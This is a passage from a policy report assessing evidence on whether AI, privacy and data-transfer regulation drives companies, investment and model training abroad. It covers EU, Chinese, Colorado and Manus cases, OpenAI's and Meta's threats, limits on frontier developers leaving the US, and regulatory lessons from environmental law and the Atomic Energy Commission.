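The timing of the decline would help to settle this. ChatGPT is an unlikely cause if the gap opened in the second half of 2021, before its release, but a more likely one than the AI Act, proposed two years earlier, if the gap opened in 2023. Comparisons with Britain and Canada would also help. If they fell behind the United States by as much as the EU did, the Act would be an unlikely cause, although British firms that sell in the EU must follow it too. Europe's energy crisis of 2022 also complicates the question, because it made starting any company there harder.

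Relocation would distort the estimate, because a founder who starts a company in the United States instead of the EU lowers one count and raises the other. If each would have had 100 new companies, but ten European founders go to the United States, the counts become 90 and 110. The EU's decline relative to the United States is then 20 companies, twice the number it lost.

Share prices suggest that the AI Act may help some companies at the expense of others. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, examines how investors reacted when the act was proposed in April 2021. Companies that were more established in the EU and were hiring AI staff faster earned higher returns around the announcement. The effect was stronger for high-risk AI and for firms with experience of compliance. Investors apparently expected these firms to cope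 with the law better than their rivals. If they were right, the act could reduce the number of start-ups and leave large companies with more of the market.

The announcement of the EU AI Act seems to have changed little in medicine, where AI companies already faced strict rules. *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access* (Graham and Nur Akcan, 2026) examined approvals, patents and venture funding for AI-enabled healthcare over six years. It found no sustained and statistically significant change. The one exception was a source from the OECD, which showed a difference in averages between EU and other countries.

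### American investors and the GDPR

The GDPR has a longer record to study than the AI Act. It is also a market-access rule, so in theory it should have little effect on where investors put their money.

*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effect of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation using records of 97,717 venture deals from 2014 to 2019 in the United States and 24 European countries, including Britain. After the regulation took effect in May 2018, the monthly number of European deals led by American investors fell by 20.63% relative to deals in American companies, and the amount invested fell by 13.15%. The average European country had about 1.5 such deals a month, so it lost roughly one every three months. The estimated falls for European investors were smaller, at 12.98% and 4.50%, and neither was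 statistically significant.

According to *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that published the paper, Europe lost about $1.6 billion a year in American investment, but the effect weakened as investors adapted. Instead of leaving, some Americans joined rounds that Europeans led, which was the main reason European deals became about 37% more likely to include investors from both sides of the Atlantic. A European partner can presumably judge more easily whether a start-up complies with the law.

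A comparison of Europe with America can't rule out the effects of other shocks to Europe in 2018, such as uncertainty about Brexit. Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), in a revised version with the same title, therefore also compared industries that rely heavily on personal data with those that don't. This removes the effect of any shock that hit all European start-ups equally. In the data-heavy European industries, funding rounds with American but no European investors fell by 19.2% in relative terms. This is the best evidence in the field that a digital law changed the flow of investment, because any alternative explanation would need another event in Europe at about the same time that mostly affected data-heavy firms.

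Some of those firms worked on AI. The original version counted a venture as data-related if its keywords included terms such as AI, social media or e-commerce. PPC Land's *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment* reports that transatlantic investment fell by over ten percentage points more for data-related ventures than for others.

A market-access rule can still put local companies at a disadvantage. A start-up in Berlin probably finds its first customers in Europe and has to comply with European law from the beginning, while one in San Francisco can grow at home and comply later. Being able to delay matters less to a frontier model developer, which usually wants to sell everywhere from the start.

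### Data-transfer rules and data centres

Some strict rules attract investment. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) examines laws that limit the transfer of personal data abroad. It uses data from 2010 to 2024 on 158 countries, 71 of which adopted restrictions at least as strict as the GDPR's.

Across all countries, a tighter law was followed by 0.68 extra data centres a year, an increase of about 21%. This estimate is too imprecise to rely on, because its 95% interval ranges from about 1.2 fewer centres to 2.6 more. The effect was clearer in countries whose industries sell mainly to final consumers and so handle more personal data. These countries gained about 1.3 extra centres a year, or 33%, and their new capacity rose by 78.7 megawatts a year, from an average of 17.3 before the law. The capacity figures may be too high for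 older sites, because the database records each centre's latest size instead of its size when it opened.

Kässi and Lehdonvirta made a good attempt to rule out other causes. A government that restricts data transfers may also subsidise data centres, and the subsidy could explain the growth. They therefore looked at cryptocurrency mines, which benefit from similar industrial policies but process no personal data, and found no increase. They also found that neighbouring countries did not lose data centres when a country tightened its law.

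The result for consumer-facing economies is still somewhat fragile. Testing several groups of countries gives a good chance of finding an effect in one of them by luck. Correcting for this raises the p-value to 0.18, which is not significant. Capping extreme values lowers it to 0.001, so a few very large numbers seem to account for the uncertainty.

A frontier AI law shouldn't be expected to have the same effect. Restrictions on data transfers attract data centres because they make it harder to process the data elsewhere, but a duty to test models or report incidents creates no need for local data centres. Data centres that serve users also have to be fairly close to them, whereas a developer can train a model on another continent. Governments that want domestic computing may still find the study encouraging, since it suggests that a rule can attract private investment they would otherwise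 have to subsidise. The companies that must use those centres bear the cost. In the paper's theoretical model, a stricter law raises the price of computing and reduces how much firms use in total, even as domestic capacity grows.

### Where AI founders and start-ups go

Regulation is only one of the things founders consider. *The Evolution of U.S. Entrepreneurial and Innovation Ecosystems in Artificial Intelligence* (Hong, Hsu and Subramanian, 2024) followed 180,138 people who had filed AI patents and examined moves to start-ups in other American cities between 2001 and 2018. It measured a city's intellectual pull by how often an inventor's patents cited work done there. Doubling those citations was associated with a 23% higher chance of moving to a start-up in that city, and an extra 100,000 computing workers with a 7.6% higher chance. The supply of venture capital made no significant difference.

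This suggests that AI founders go where they can learn from others and hire specialists, and that a law would have to be very burdensome to outweigh that. But all the moves were within the United States, under the same national law, so the study doesn't measure how people respond to a different country's rules.

Money seems to matter more for international moves. Stefan Weik, Ann-Kristin Achleitner and Reiner Braun of CEFS, a research centre at the Technical University of Munich, tracked 11,000 venture-backed start-ups from 17 European countries. About 6% moved abroad, mostly to the United States, and investment from foreign venture capitalists strongly predicted a move. UCLA Anderson Review describes another study in which only 1.4% of venture-backed firms moved to another country after their first funding round, most often to the home country of their early investors or a place where those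 investors had strong connections. The direction of cause is uncertain in both studies, because a founder who already plans to move to California has good reason to look for Californian investors.

Surveys suggest a larger role for regulation. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports that 24% of the founders in one survey had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. That figure includes founders who were only considering a move, and it is several times the rate of actual moves in most studies, which count moves made for any reason. The press comment on the figure came from CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies.

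### Fewer start-ups, less investment and relocation

A law can have different effects on the number of start-ups, the money invested in them and their location. If a would-be founder in Lyon stays in a salaried job, there is one fewer start-up, but no company has relocated. If an American fund invests less in an existing Lyon company, investment falls while the number of companies stays the same. A company that moves its legal headquarters to Delaware counts as having relocated, even if all its engineers remain in Lyon.

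The GDPR appears to have had uneven effects. The Milan thesis found only a slight and temporary effect on the creation of AI start-ups, whereas Jia and colleagues found that American-led deals fell by about a fifth. These are different outcomes, so using one figure in place of the other would give a wrong picture of the law's effects.

Jia and colleagues suggest that promising start-ups may leave Europe if American investors withdraw, but they did not test this. The Munich results suggest the opposite, since start-ups with American investors are the most likely to leave. A law that deterred those investors could therefore reduce investment in Europe but also reduce the number of start-ups that leave.

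Most relocations are partial. *New evidence on startup relocation*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that 3.3% to 4.3% of venture-backed European start-ups relocate, and that 97% of these keep some operations at home. The European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2025) counts a firm as relocated if it moves a key part of the business, such as its holding company or executive team. Science|Business reports that every firm interviewed for that study had kept its technical and research work in the EU. The relocation claim concerns AI development, so those firms have not relocated by its definition.

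The moves can still do harm. The 6% of start-ups that moved in the Munich data accounted for 17% of the value that all the start-ups created, so the average mover was worth about three times as much as the average company that stayed. Some of the tax revenue and much of the control over strategy probably went with them. A government that wants a national champion has reason to worry about losing the company's headquarters, while a safety regulator should care more about where companies train their models and who may use them.

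### Why these samples miss the frontier developers

Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If five of the 55,000 start-ups in the Milan thesis were frontier developers and all five left Europe, the total would fall by less than 0.01%. No statistical test would detect their departure, although it would be the most important event in the data for anyone interested in frontier regulation.

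Investment totals have the opposite problem, because a few companies dominate them. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that very large deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment. It also shows how much one entry can distort a regional figure. IT infrastructure took 65% of European AI venture capital in 2025, but only 28% when calculated from the entries for the EU's 27 members.

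Fortune (2026) quotes the venture investor Carl Fritjofsson, who thinks lighter American AI rules are attracting European founders despite stricter immigration policy, and notes that American companies took 83% of the world's venture capital in the first quarter of 2026. If a few very large rounds account for much of that share, it reflects the cost of training frontier models more than founders' views of the AI Act.

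The studies of the AI Act also cannot measure how companies reacted to its rules for general-purpose models, because they test the effect of the April 2021 proposal, which did not yet contain those rules. The rules began to apply only in August 2025, and none of the data on patents, research spending or new companies extend that far.

Frontier developers also won't necessarily behave like start-ups. A company with six employees can move in a month, but it can't afford a compliance department. A frontier developer can easily afford one, but it depends on thousands of specialists, and on power and chips that few places can supply. If the pull of expertise that Hong and colleagues measured also applies to those specialists, the developer's research staff will be hard to move. Its next training run is easier to move, because engineers in San Francisco can use a data centre in Norway or Abu Dhabi.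 A single relocation rate for "AI companies" would hide this difference between staff and training runs.

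## Observed moves and threats to leave

Since 2023, AI developers have moved training runs without moving their researchers, changed their legal seats without moving either, and withheld products from individual markets without relocating. In the best documented cases, privacy law, export controls and investment rules mattered more than frontier safety laws, although most frontier laws are too new to have caused many companies to move.

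### Products withheld from the EU

Several American companies have released AI products late in the EU, or not at all. Google opened its chatbot Bard to most of the world in May 2023 but delayed the EU launch until July because Ireland's Data Protection Commission wanted more information about privacy. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features and blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes large platforms work with rivals' products. American iPhone users got the features in October 2024, and EU users got them about five months later.

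In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. When the first of them came out that September, the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The licence for Llama 4, released in April 2025, had the same restriction. People in the EU could still use products that other companies had built on these models.

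Meta blamed unpredictable European regulation for its decision to withhold the models from the EU. The immediate dispute was about privacy, as the Irish regulator had asked Meta in June 2024 to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Meta still planned to release the models in Britain, whose privacy law is nearly the same as the EU's, so uncertainty about how the regulator would apply the law seems to have mattered more than how strict it was. The AI Act probably played a smaller part, because its duties for general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025.

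Withholding a model can harm a sovereign AI programme. Llama is the most common starting point for national models, and a European project could not have started from the versions Meta withheld. But Meta's decision didn't change where it trained them, so it isn't evidence that AI development left Europe. The decision fits the theory that the main risk of market-access rules is that a country loses access to the product.

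### Chinese training runs in South-East Asia

Computing is the clearest example of work moving abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025 four Chinese engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips there. The engineers used the data on the drives to train a model and planned to take the results home. The company's staff and legal seat stayed in China.

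Larger Chinese companies have also trained models abroad. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asian data centres, and that such training had increased since April, when the US government restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. DeepSeek was reportedly an exception, because it had built up a stock of Nvidia chips and could train in China.

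The chip shortage created by American export controls explains why Chinese companies trained models abroad much better than China's AI rules do. DeepSeek did not move its training abroad, although it was subject to the same rules as Alibaba and ByteDance and would have had the same reason to leave if those rules were the cause. China's rules on generative AI also exempt research and training, so companies had little regulation to avoid by training elsewhere.

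The Chinese cases show that companies can move a training run abroad within months when they have a strong enough reason. A company that could rent enough chips abroad could therefore easily avoid a safety law that covered only models trained within a state's borders. Chinese developers now have fewer options for renting chips abroad, because since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply these developers with significant computing power.

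### Manus moves to Singapore

Manus, a start-up founded in Beijing, moved both staff and its legal seat. Its AI agent runs on other companies' language models, so Manus is not a frontier developer.

TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025) reports that Manus's parent company had existed in Singapore since August 2023. At first the Chinese company kept operational control. In spring 2025 the American investment firm Benchmark led a $75 million funding round, which the US Treasury then reviewed. UTS (2026), an Australian university, reports that by mid-2025 the Singapore company and a Cayman Islands holding company had replaced the Beijing-centred structure. Zhang (2025), a reporter for the Chinese technology site TMTPost, found that more than 40 core technical employees had moved to Singapore and that Manus was laying off some of its roughly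 120 staff in China.

American restrictions seem to have been the main cause of Manus's move. The United States limits American investment in Chinese AI companies, and Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) says that Manus also wanted to use American models such as Claude. Chinese rules may have contributed too. KSL's *China orders Meta to unwind $2B purchase of AI startup Manus*, a Reuters report, says that the move also let the company avoid Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Those limits protect China's industry and have nothing to do with AI safety.

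In December 2025 Meta announced that it was buying Manus and that Manus would close its remaining operations in China. According to Fortune (2026), the Chinese authorities quickly announced a review, noting that Manus still relied on Chinese talent and technology. In March they summoned two of the founders to Beijing and then barred them from leaving the country. On 27 April they ordered the companies to undo the sale, although Manus staff were already working in Meta's Singapore offices.

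Meta complied and cut Manus off from its own internal data in early June, according to The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026). Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026) reports that Manus became independent again on 1 September, led by its founders, after Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought it back for $2 billion. Manus had considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported in June.

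Being legally based in Singapore gave Manus little protection, because Beijing still had power over its founders. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that a relocated company's core value may still depend on Chinese talent, research or data, which is why Beijing saw the sale of Manus as a matter of national security.

China has since made similar moves harder. On 1 July it introduced new rules on outbound investment, which Lim and Loo's *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (2026) connects with the Manus deal. Since 15 September, its exit rules have let officials stop citizens from leaving if their departure would endanger industrial or technological security, according to IANS's *China’s new ‘digital iron curtain’* (2026). InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), citing Bloomberg,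 reports that some AI executives' spouses and children now need permission even for short trips.

In October the government also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that these would cover deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology, but not providing access through an API. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling foreigners access to such a model, but would need permission to install it in their data centres. The American order against Anthropic in June was broader because it also covered foreigners who only used the models.

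These measures may keep established companies in China but also give ambitious engineers a reason to leave before they become important enough to need permission. Bloomberg's report makes the same point. A count of relocating companies would miss an engineer who emigrates at 23 and founds a company in Singapore.

### Colorado's 98 companies

The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Relocations Tracker* lists 98 companies that the state had lost or failed to attract since 2019. Critics of Colorado's 2024 AI law could cite this figure, and PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026) repeats it while discussing the law and other regulations.

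The AI law was not in force when any of them made its decision. Its final starting date was 30 June 2026, but a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement that April (McDermott, *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*). It will never take effect, because the state has replaced it with the milder law, which starts in January 2027 (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026).

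Most of these companies left too early to have been anticipating the law. Of the tracker's 99 entries, which include one company twice, 58 are dated before May 2024, when the governor signed the law. Among the entries that give reasons, none mentions the AI law. The reasons include building regulations, energy costs, skilled labour and, for five of the 27 entries in 2025, a merger or acquisition. One company, Desert Harvest, left because of unspecified "new laws". Rocky Mountain Voice quoted an owner, apparently of the same company, who blamed tax thresholds.

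The list also counts very different events as losses. According to Steamboat Pilot's *Nearly 100 Colorado businesses have left or scaled back operations since 2019*, 54.5% of those listed left completely, 33.3% kept some presence in the state and 12%, including a museum, had never come. The largest entry, with 2,400 jobs, is aircraft company Boom Supersonic's expansion in North Carolina. The list dates it to July 2024, but Boom had chosen its factory site there in January 2022, more than two years before Colorado passed the AI law.

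At least two of the companies work on AI. Arturo, which analyses images of property for insurers, moved to Utah in December 2024. The law covered some uses of AI in insurance, so it could have been a factor, but the tracker lists no reason. Veritone moved its headquarters to California, the second most common destination after Texas, with ten of the listed companies.

Colorado may well have a wider problem with its business climate. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce's *New Report Tracks Colorado Company Relocations, Lost Opportunities to Other States* (2026) counts 70 public-company headquarters lost since 2022 and 36 gained. Governor Jared Polis replies that far more companies are arriving than leaving. Both could be right, since most companies are not publicly traded. Neither claim separates the effect of the AI law from the effects of taxes, sick-leave rules, wage-transparency rules and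 environmental reviews.

Palantir, a data-analysis company, is a better candidate, though it left too late for the tracker. It announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to Miami. Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026) found that the new address was a shared office in Aventura, north of the city, so at first the company had probably moved little more than its legal seat. Palantir had told investors that the AI law might be a burden. But according to the Miami Herald's *Anti-ICE protests were a ‘risk factor’ for tech firm*, its annual report also warned about protests over its government contracts. A union organiser who had joined the protests told CBS News that no single thing drove the company away, and named both the protests and the law as reasons. The law may have contributed, but nobody outside Palantir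 can tell how much.

### What founders said about the draft AI Act

Campaigners against the EU's AI Act often cited a survey in which 16% of AI start-ups were considering stopping AI development or leaving the EU. The figure comes from Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), a joint project of European AI associations and start-up centres. It questioned 113 start-ups in six countries in October and November 2022.

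The survey reports the same result as 16% in its summary and about 12% in its main text, without explaining the difference. The 16% may be a share of the 113 companies and the 12% a share of their 142 answers, since companies could choose more than one. This fits only roughly, because 17 answers would be 15% of the companies and 12% of the answers, while 18 would be 16% and 13%. The 16% figure also appears in *AI Act Impact Survey* (2022), slides by appliedAI, the German organisation that led the project.

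The questionnaire offered "Shutdown" and "Relocation" as separate answers, but the published figures combine them, so the number of companies planning to leave was smaller than the combined figure. If half of eighteen combined answers were for relocation, for example, nine companies would have chosen it. About 16% of respondents expected the act to help their business.

The respondents were also judging a draft of the act. Between 33% and 50% thought their systems would count as high-risk, while the European Commission had assumed 5% to 15%, and the survey did not test how well they understood the rules. Companies that moved would still have been subject to the act if they sold in Europe, as a note in the questionnaire explained.

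Nobody appears to have checked what the 113 companies did next. The Joint Research Centre estimates that few European start-ups relocate for any reason, which suggests that most of them stayed. In the survey's one direct report of a move, an investor wrote that their firm had decided to "flip" a high-risk AI start-up to the United States purely because of the risk of such regulation. In a flip, a new American parent company takes over the European one. The founders and engineers can stay where they are, so this is evidence that the draft act changed a company's legal seat, but not that it moved any AI development.

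### Threats compared with actions

Large companies have also threatened to leave, or let others believe that they might.

| Date | Threat or reported plan | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act | Stayed, announced a Dublin office that September, and announced in 2025 that it would sign the Code of Practice |
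| July 2024 | Meta would withhold multimodal models from the EU | Withheld them |
| July 2024 | SpaceX and X would move their headquarters from California to Texas | Moved them |
| September 2025 | OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California | Stayed, and promised the state's attorney general that it would remain |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the 2023 remark to reporters in London, objecting that the draft act might classify ChatGPT as high-risk. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. His threat looks like a bluff, but we can't know what OpenAI would have done under that draft, because it changed before it became law. The final act does not automatically treat general-purpose models as high-risk. Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from Europe, not to move OpenAI's main research, which was in San Francisco.

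The two Californian cases had little to do with AI safety. Elon Musk said that a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity was his final reason for moving SpaceX and X. A month later he supported SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had discussed leaving because of resistance to its plan to restructure its non-profit, though the company played this down. OpenAI had also warned that SB 1047 would drive engineers out of the state, but the governor vetoed the bill, so the warning remains untested. No large developer is known to have left over SB 53, which took effect in January 2026.

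The companies carried out the threats that were easy to carry out. Meta only had to add a clause to a licence, and Musk's companies already had operations in Texas. OpenAI did not carry out its threats, which would have meant giving up the European market in one case and risking the loss of many of its researchers in the other. A legislator can judge such a threat better by what the company would lose by carrying it out than by how firmly the company makes it.

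### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, argues that a frontier developer's threat to leave the country is empty, because the president could stop it from leaving and probably would. Redwood defines leaving as escaping the American government's power. A company that moved its headquarters to Toronto but kept renting American data centres would still be within that government's reach. To become independent, it would have to take its chips, money, intellectual property and staff with it.

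The argument is strongest for chips. Taking a controlled chip out of the United States is an export even if its owner doesn't change, so the government can forbid it. Smugglers typically move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would need to move millions, which sit in data centres that officials can easily watch. Buying replacements abroad would be no easier, because the US government could threaten chipmakers with the loss of American equipment and software.

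The objection is that the government has often been relaxed about chip exports, allowing some sales to China and supporting large data centres in the Gulf. Redwood replies that chip exports earn money for American companies and spread American technology, while a departing developer would take profits and control with it. The distinction is reasonable, but it concerns what officials would want to do, and they have the same legal power in both cases.

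The second premise is that the president could cut off a departing company's finances. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, without asking Congress. The company could lose its American investors and bank accounts. Foreign banks that do business in the United States would avoid it too, so it might struggle to pay salaries. A court might doubt that a move to Canada or France was such a threat, but the company would need its money while the judges were deciding.

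Model weights are a file, so they are harder to control than chips or bank accounts. Redwood relies on the emergency powers act here too, but that act exempts "information or informational materials". Federal judges relied partly on this exemption when they blocked restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Another export-control letter from the Commerce Department would probably have a better legal basis. Redwood also argues that the company could hardly hide the theft of its own model, because a very capable system appearing abroad without a long training run would raise suspicion. Detecting the theft might lead to prosecutions, but it wouldn't recover the weights.

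The last premise is that the US government would have the political will to stop a frontier developer from leaving. Redwood compares such a departure to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, moving to Canada, and expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support stopping it. The speed and breadth of the June 2026 order against Anthropic are good evidence for this premise. China's treatment of Manus, a far less important company than a frontier developer, is further evidence that a great power will stop a company from leaving.

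But Manus did manage to leave China. It closed its offices there in July 2025, and Beijing intervened only after Meta tried to buy it. People can leave even more easily than companies. Redwood's measures would not stop an American engineer from taking a job in Paris, and an experienced group can start a serious competitor. Mistral's founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, although they were already working in France. A group that left would have to start without its former employer's weights or chips, so it might need years to catch up.

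Redwood's argument is convincing against a sudden departure that the president opposes. It doesn't apply to moves between states, such as from California to Texas. It also depends on the president's attitude, since a president who disliked a safety law passed by Congress might not use emergency powers to keep companies under it.

### Growing abroad without leaving

A developer can also increase the share of its computing that is abroad without relocating any existing hardware, by choosing where to expand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 90 units of computing in the United States and 10 abroad. If it adds 30 at home and 100 abroad over the next few years, it will have 110 of its 230 units, or 48%, outside the country.

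Redwood expects even a gradual exit to provoke a backlash. It points out that the Biden administration's abandoned diffusion rule would have required companies to keep at least half their computing in the United States. The present government, however, has promoted the Abu Dhabi campus, where OpenAI plans to be a customer, so growth abroad has so far had official support. That growth hasn't made developers independent of the United States, because the chips need American licences and American companies are to operate much of the site. Developers there would gain some bargaining power if the American grid ran short of electricity, but the government could still refuse them the next generation of chips.

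Lighter AI rules are a poor explanation for these sites. When OpenAI and its partners announced the Abu Dhabi project in May 2025, the United States had no federal frontier law and California had not passed SB 53. Training in Abu Dhabi also wouldn't avoid such laws, because a developer that sold in San Francisco and Berlin would have the same duties under Californian and EU law whether it trained there or in Texas.

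Electricity and capital explain the choice better. The UAE offered a five-gigawatt site and state-backed investors, while new data centres in parts of the United States may wait years for a grid connection. The UAE also agreed to finance American data centres at least as large as its own, which helped win Washington's approval for the chips. Permitting rules may have mattered too, since a government that controls the land and the power company can issue permits quickly. That is a reason for American states to speed up their permits, but it has little bearing on whether developers should have to test their models.

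Lighter regulation also does not easily explain OpenAI's plans in Norway. In July 2025 the company announced a data centre near Narvik, in the far north, where hydropower is cheap and the climate helps with cooling. Norway belongs to the European Economic Area and is preparing to adopt the EU's AI Act, so a company trying to avoid AI regulation would be unlikely to choose it. The relocation claim would have better support if a developer that could get the same power, capital and chips in two countries chose the one without a frontier law.

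## Evidence from other industries

Researchers have counted violations, fines and relocations in older industries, which have longer records than frontier AI. No other industry closely matches AI, so the value of each comparison depends on which features the industry shares with AI.

### How regulators treat public facilities

A government that owns part of an AI developer may be reluctant to punish it. Researchers can study a similar situation in American environmental law, where public and private owners run the same kinds of facility under the same rules. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compares public and private facilities under the Clean Air Act and the Safe Drinking Water Act. The Clean Air Act data cover 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. The Safe Drinking Water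 Act data cover 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, 89% of them public.

In the air data, just over 11% of facilities were breaking the rules and just over 5% were high-priority violators, which usually means they were exceeding pollution limits, often persistently. The average water utility committed 0.15 health violations and 0.69 monitoring violations a year. The table shows how public facilities differed from private ones after adjusting for factors such as size, past violations and local income.

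| Outcome | Public compared with private |
|---|---|
| Air: any violation | about 9% more likely |
| Air: high-priority violation | about 20% more likely |
| Water: health violations | 14% more |
| Water: monitoring violations | 29% more |
| Air: any sanction after a violation | about 1% less likely (not significant) |
| Air: a financial penalty after a violation | about 20% less likely |
| Water: formal enforcement after a violation | about 3% less likely (not significant) |

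Konisky and Teodoro attribute the extra violations mainly to money. A public utility needs political support to raise its prices or buy new equipment, while a private one can pass the cost on to customers more easily. They give political reasons for the lighter penalties. A fine on a city's waterworks falls on the people the law protects, and no regulator can credibly threaten to close the only water supply. Public bodies are also better at getting exemptions. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company owned by the federal government, lost a series of court decisions over a dam and then persuaded Congress to exempt the dam.

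Only the lighter penalties are evidence that regulators were lenient, and only one of the three penalty results is statistically significant. Konisky and Teodoro put less weight on significance because their data cover nearly every facility. That is reasonable for describing those years, but predicting how regulators will treat AI developers requires knowing whether the gaps could be due to chance. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air comparison to all large polluters, the difference in violations was no longer significant.

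The study also tests the effect of public ownership, which is different from the effect of one body being both owner and regulator. Local governments owned most of the public power plants and waterworks, while federal and state agencies enforced the law. Regulators might be even more lenient towards a company that their own ministry had funded, but these data can't show whether they would be.

The closest counterparts in AI are publicly owned models such as Switzerland's Apertus, which mostly fall outside frontier laws. Frontier developers are private companies that can raise prices and find new investors, even if some have public shareholders. A regulator could fine one without interrupting an essential service, unless government departments relied on it. The result for monitoring violations may apply more widely, because these are failures to take samples, report problems or inform the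 public, and most duties in frontier laws are similar.

### Agencies with more than one job

*Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) compares agencies that combine regulation with other work to other agencies, using scores out of 100 that the White House budget office gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008 for meeting their goals. The 38 agencies that combined regulation with other work averaged 47.9, and the other 106 averaged 56.9. The gap was about as large after adjusting for budget and political leaning, and when comparing agencies within the same department.

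This supports the worry about dual roles, but it is less clear that other work crowds out regulation. If it did, the combined agencies' regulatory programmes should have scored lower than their other programmes, but they scored 49.0 and the others scored 48.2. Combining regulation with other work seems to have made agencies worse at both.

The scores are also a poor measure of strictness, because an agency can set itself a lenient goal and meet it. Much of the other work does not involve promoting an industry. *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* finds that agencies struggle mainly when they have to support and restrain the same target. South Korea's science ministry is in that position, since it funds some of the developers it may one day have to regulate.

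### The end of the Atomic Energy Commission

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) promoted nuclear power and also licensed reactors. It tried to keep the two jobs apart, giving regulation its own director in 1961 and separate premises in 1963, but the same commissioners remained in charge of both. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the regulatory work.

A history published by the NRC describes how the AEC's priorities affected its safety research. By the late 1960s experts feared that the core of a large reactor could melt if it lost its cooling water, and that the molten fuel might escape the containment building. Safety therefore depended on an emergency cooling system that nobody had tested thoroughly. Despite complaints from its own regulatory staff, the AEC moved money from safety research to the fast breeder reactor, a new design that AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg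 called "a priority national goal".

In late 1970 and early 1971, small experiments in Idaho suggested that the emergency system might fail. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model core was 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the result was far from conclusive. But the AEC tried to keep it secret, even from the congressional committee that oversaw nuclear power. Utilities were pressing for faster licences, and Seaborg was asking President Nixon to support the breeder.

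This is good evidence that a national technology programme can weaken regulation, because the programme took money from safety research and gave officials a reason to hide an unwelcome result. However, the written rules became stricter. In June 1971 the AEC introduced standards for emergency cooling that would force some plants to run at lower power. It also proposed to cut permitted radioactive releases about a hundredfold, despite the industry's protests. The AEC knew about the cooling problem only because it paid for its own experiments, which supports the opposite view, that a state with technical expertise can regulate better.

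The AEC's attitude had begun to change before Congress abolished the agency. In October 1971 a new chairman, James Schlesinger, told industry groups not to expect the AEC to "fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles". Not everyone who wanted separate agencies wanted stricter regulation. According to the NRC, supporters of nuclear power agreed with its critics on the need for a split, and after the oil embargo of 1973 Nixon hoped that a separate agency would license plants faster. President Ford signed the law abolishing the AEC in October 1974, and its two successor agencies opened the following January (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

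Nobody seems to have measured how the split affected safety. Comparing accidents before and after it would be misleading, because reactors were becoming larger and more numerous. The NRC argues in its own history that the new agency had the final decision on safety questions, so the government's plans for developing nuclear power were less likely to override its judgement. That is plausible, though the NRC is describing itself. Four years of legal independence had evidently not changed the agency's habits enough by March 1979, when about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* quotes an NRC commissioner who believed that the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry". The report found that the NRC was so preoccupied with licensing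 that it had not given safety priority.

A Cato Institute review points out that Japan's nuclear regulator still had two conflicting jobs when the Fukushima accident happened in 2011. The book it reviews, *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2017), challenges the common view that competing missions explain such disasters.

Like an AI ministry, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) paid for the technology and employed many of the people who understood it. But the AEC could refuse to license a reactor, while no American or European frontier law makes a developer wait for a licence, so an AI regulator usually has less power to misuse in the industry's favour. It may still have a testing programme, and the AEC's record is a reason to ask who can cut that programme's budget and who decides whether to publish a bad result.

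### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

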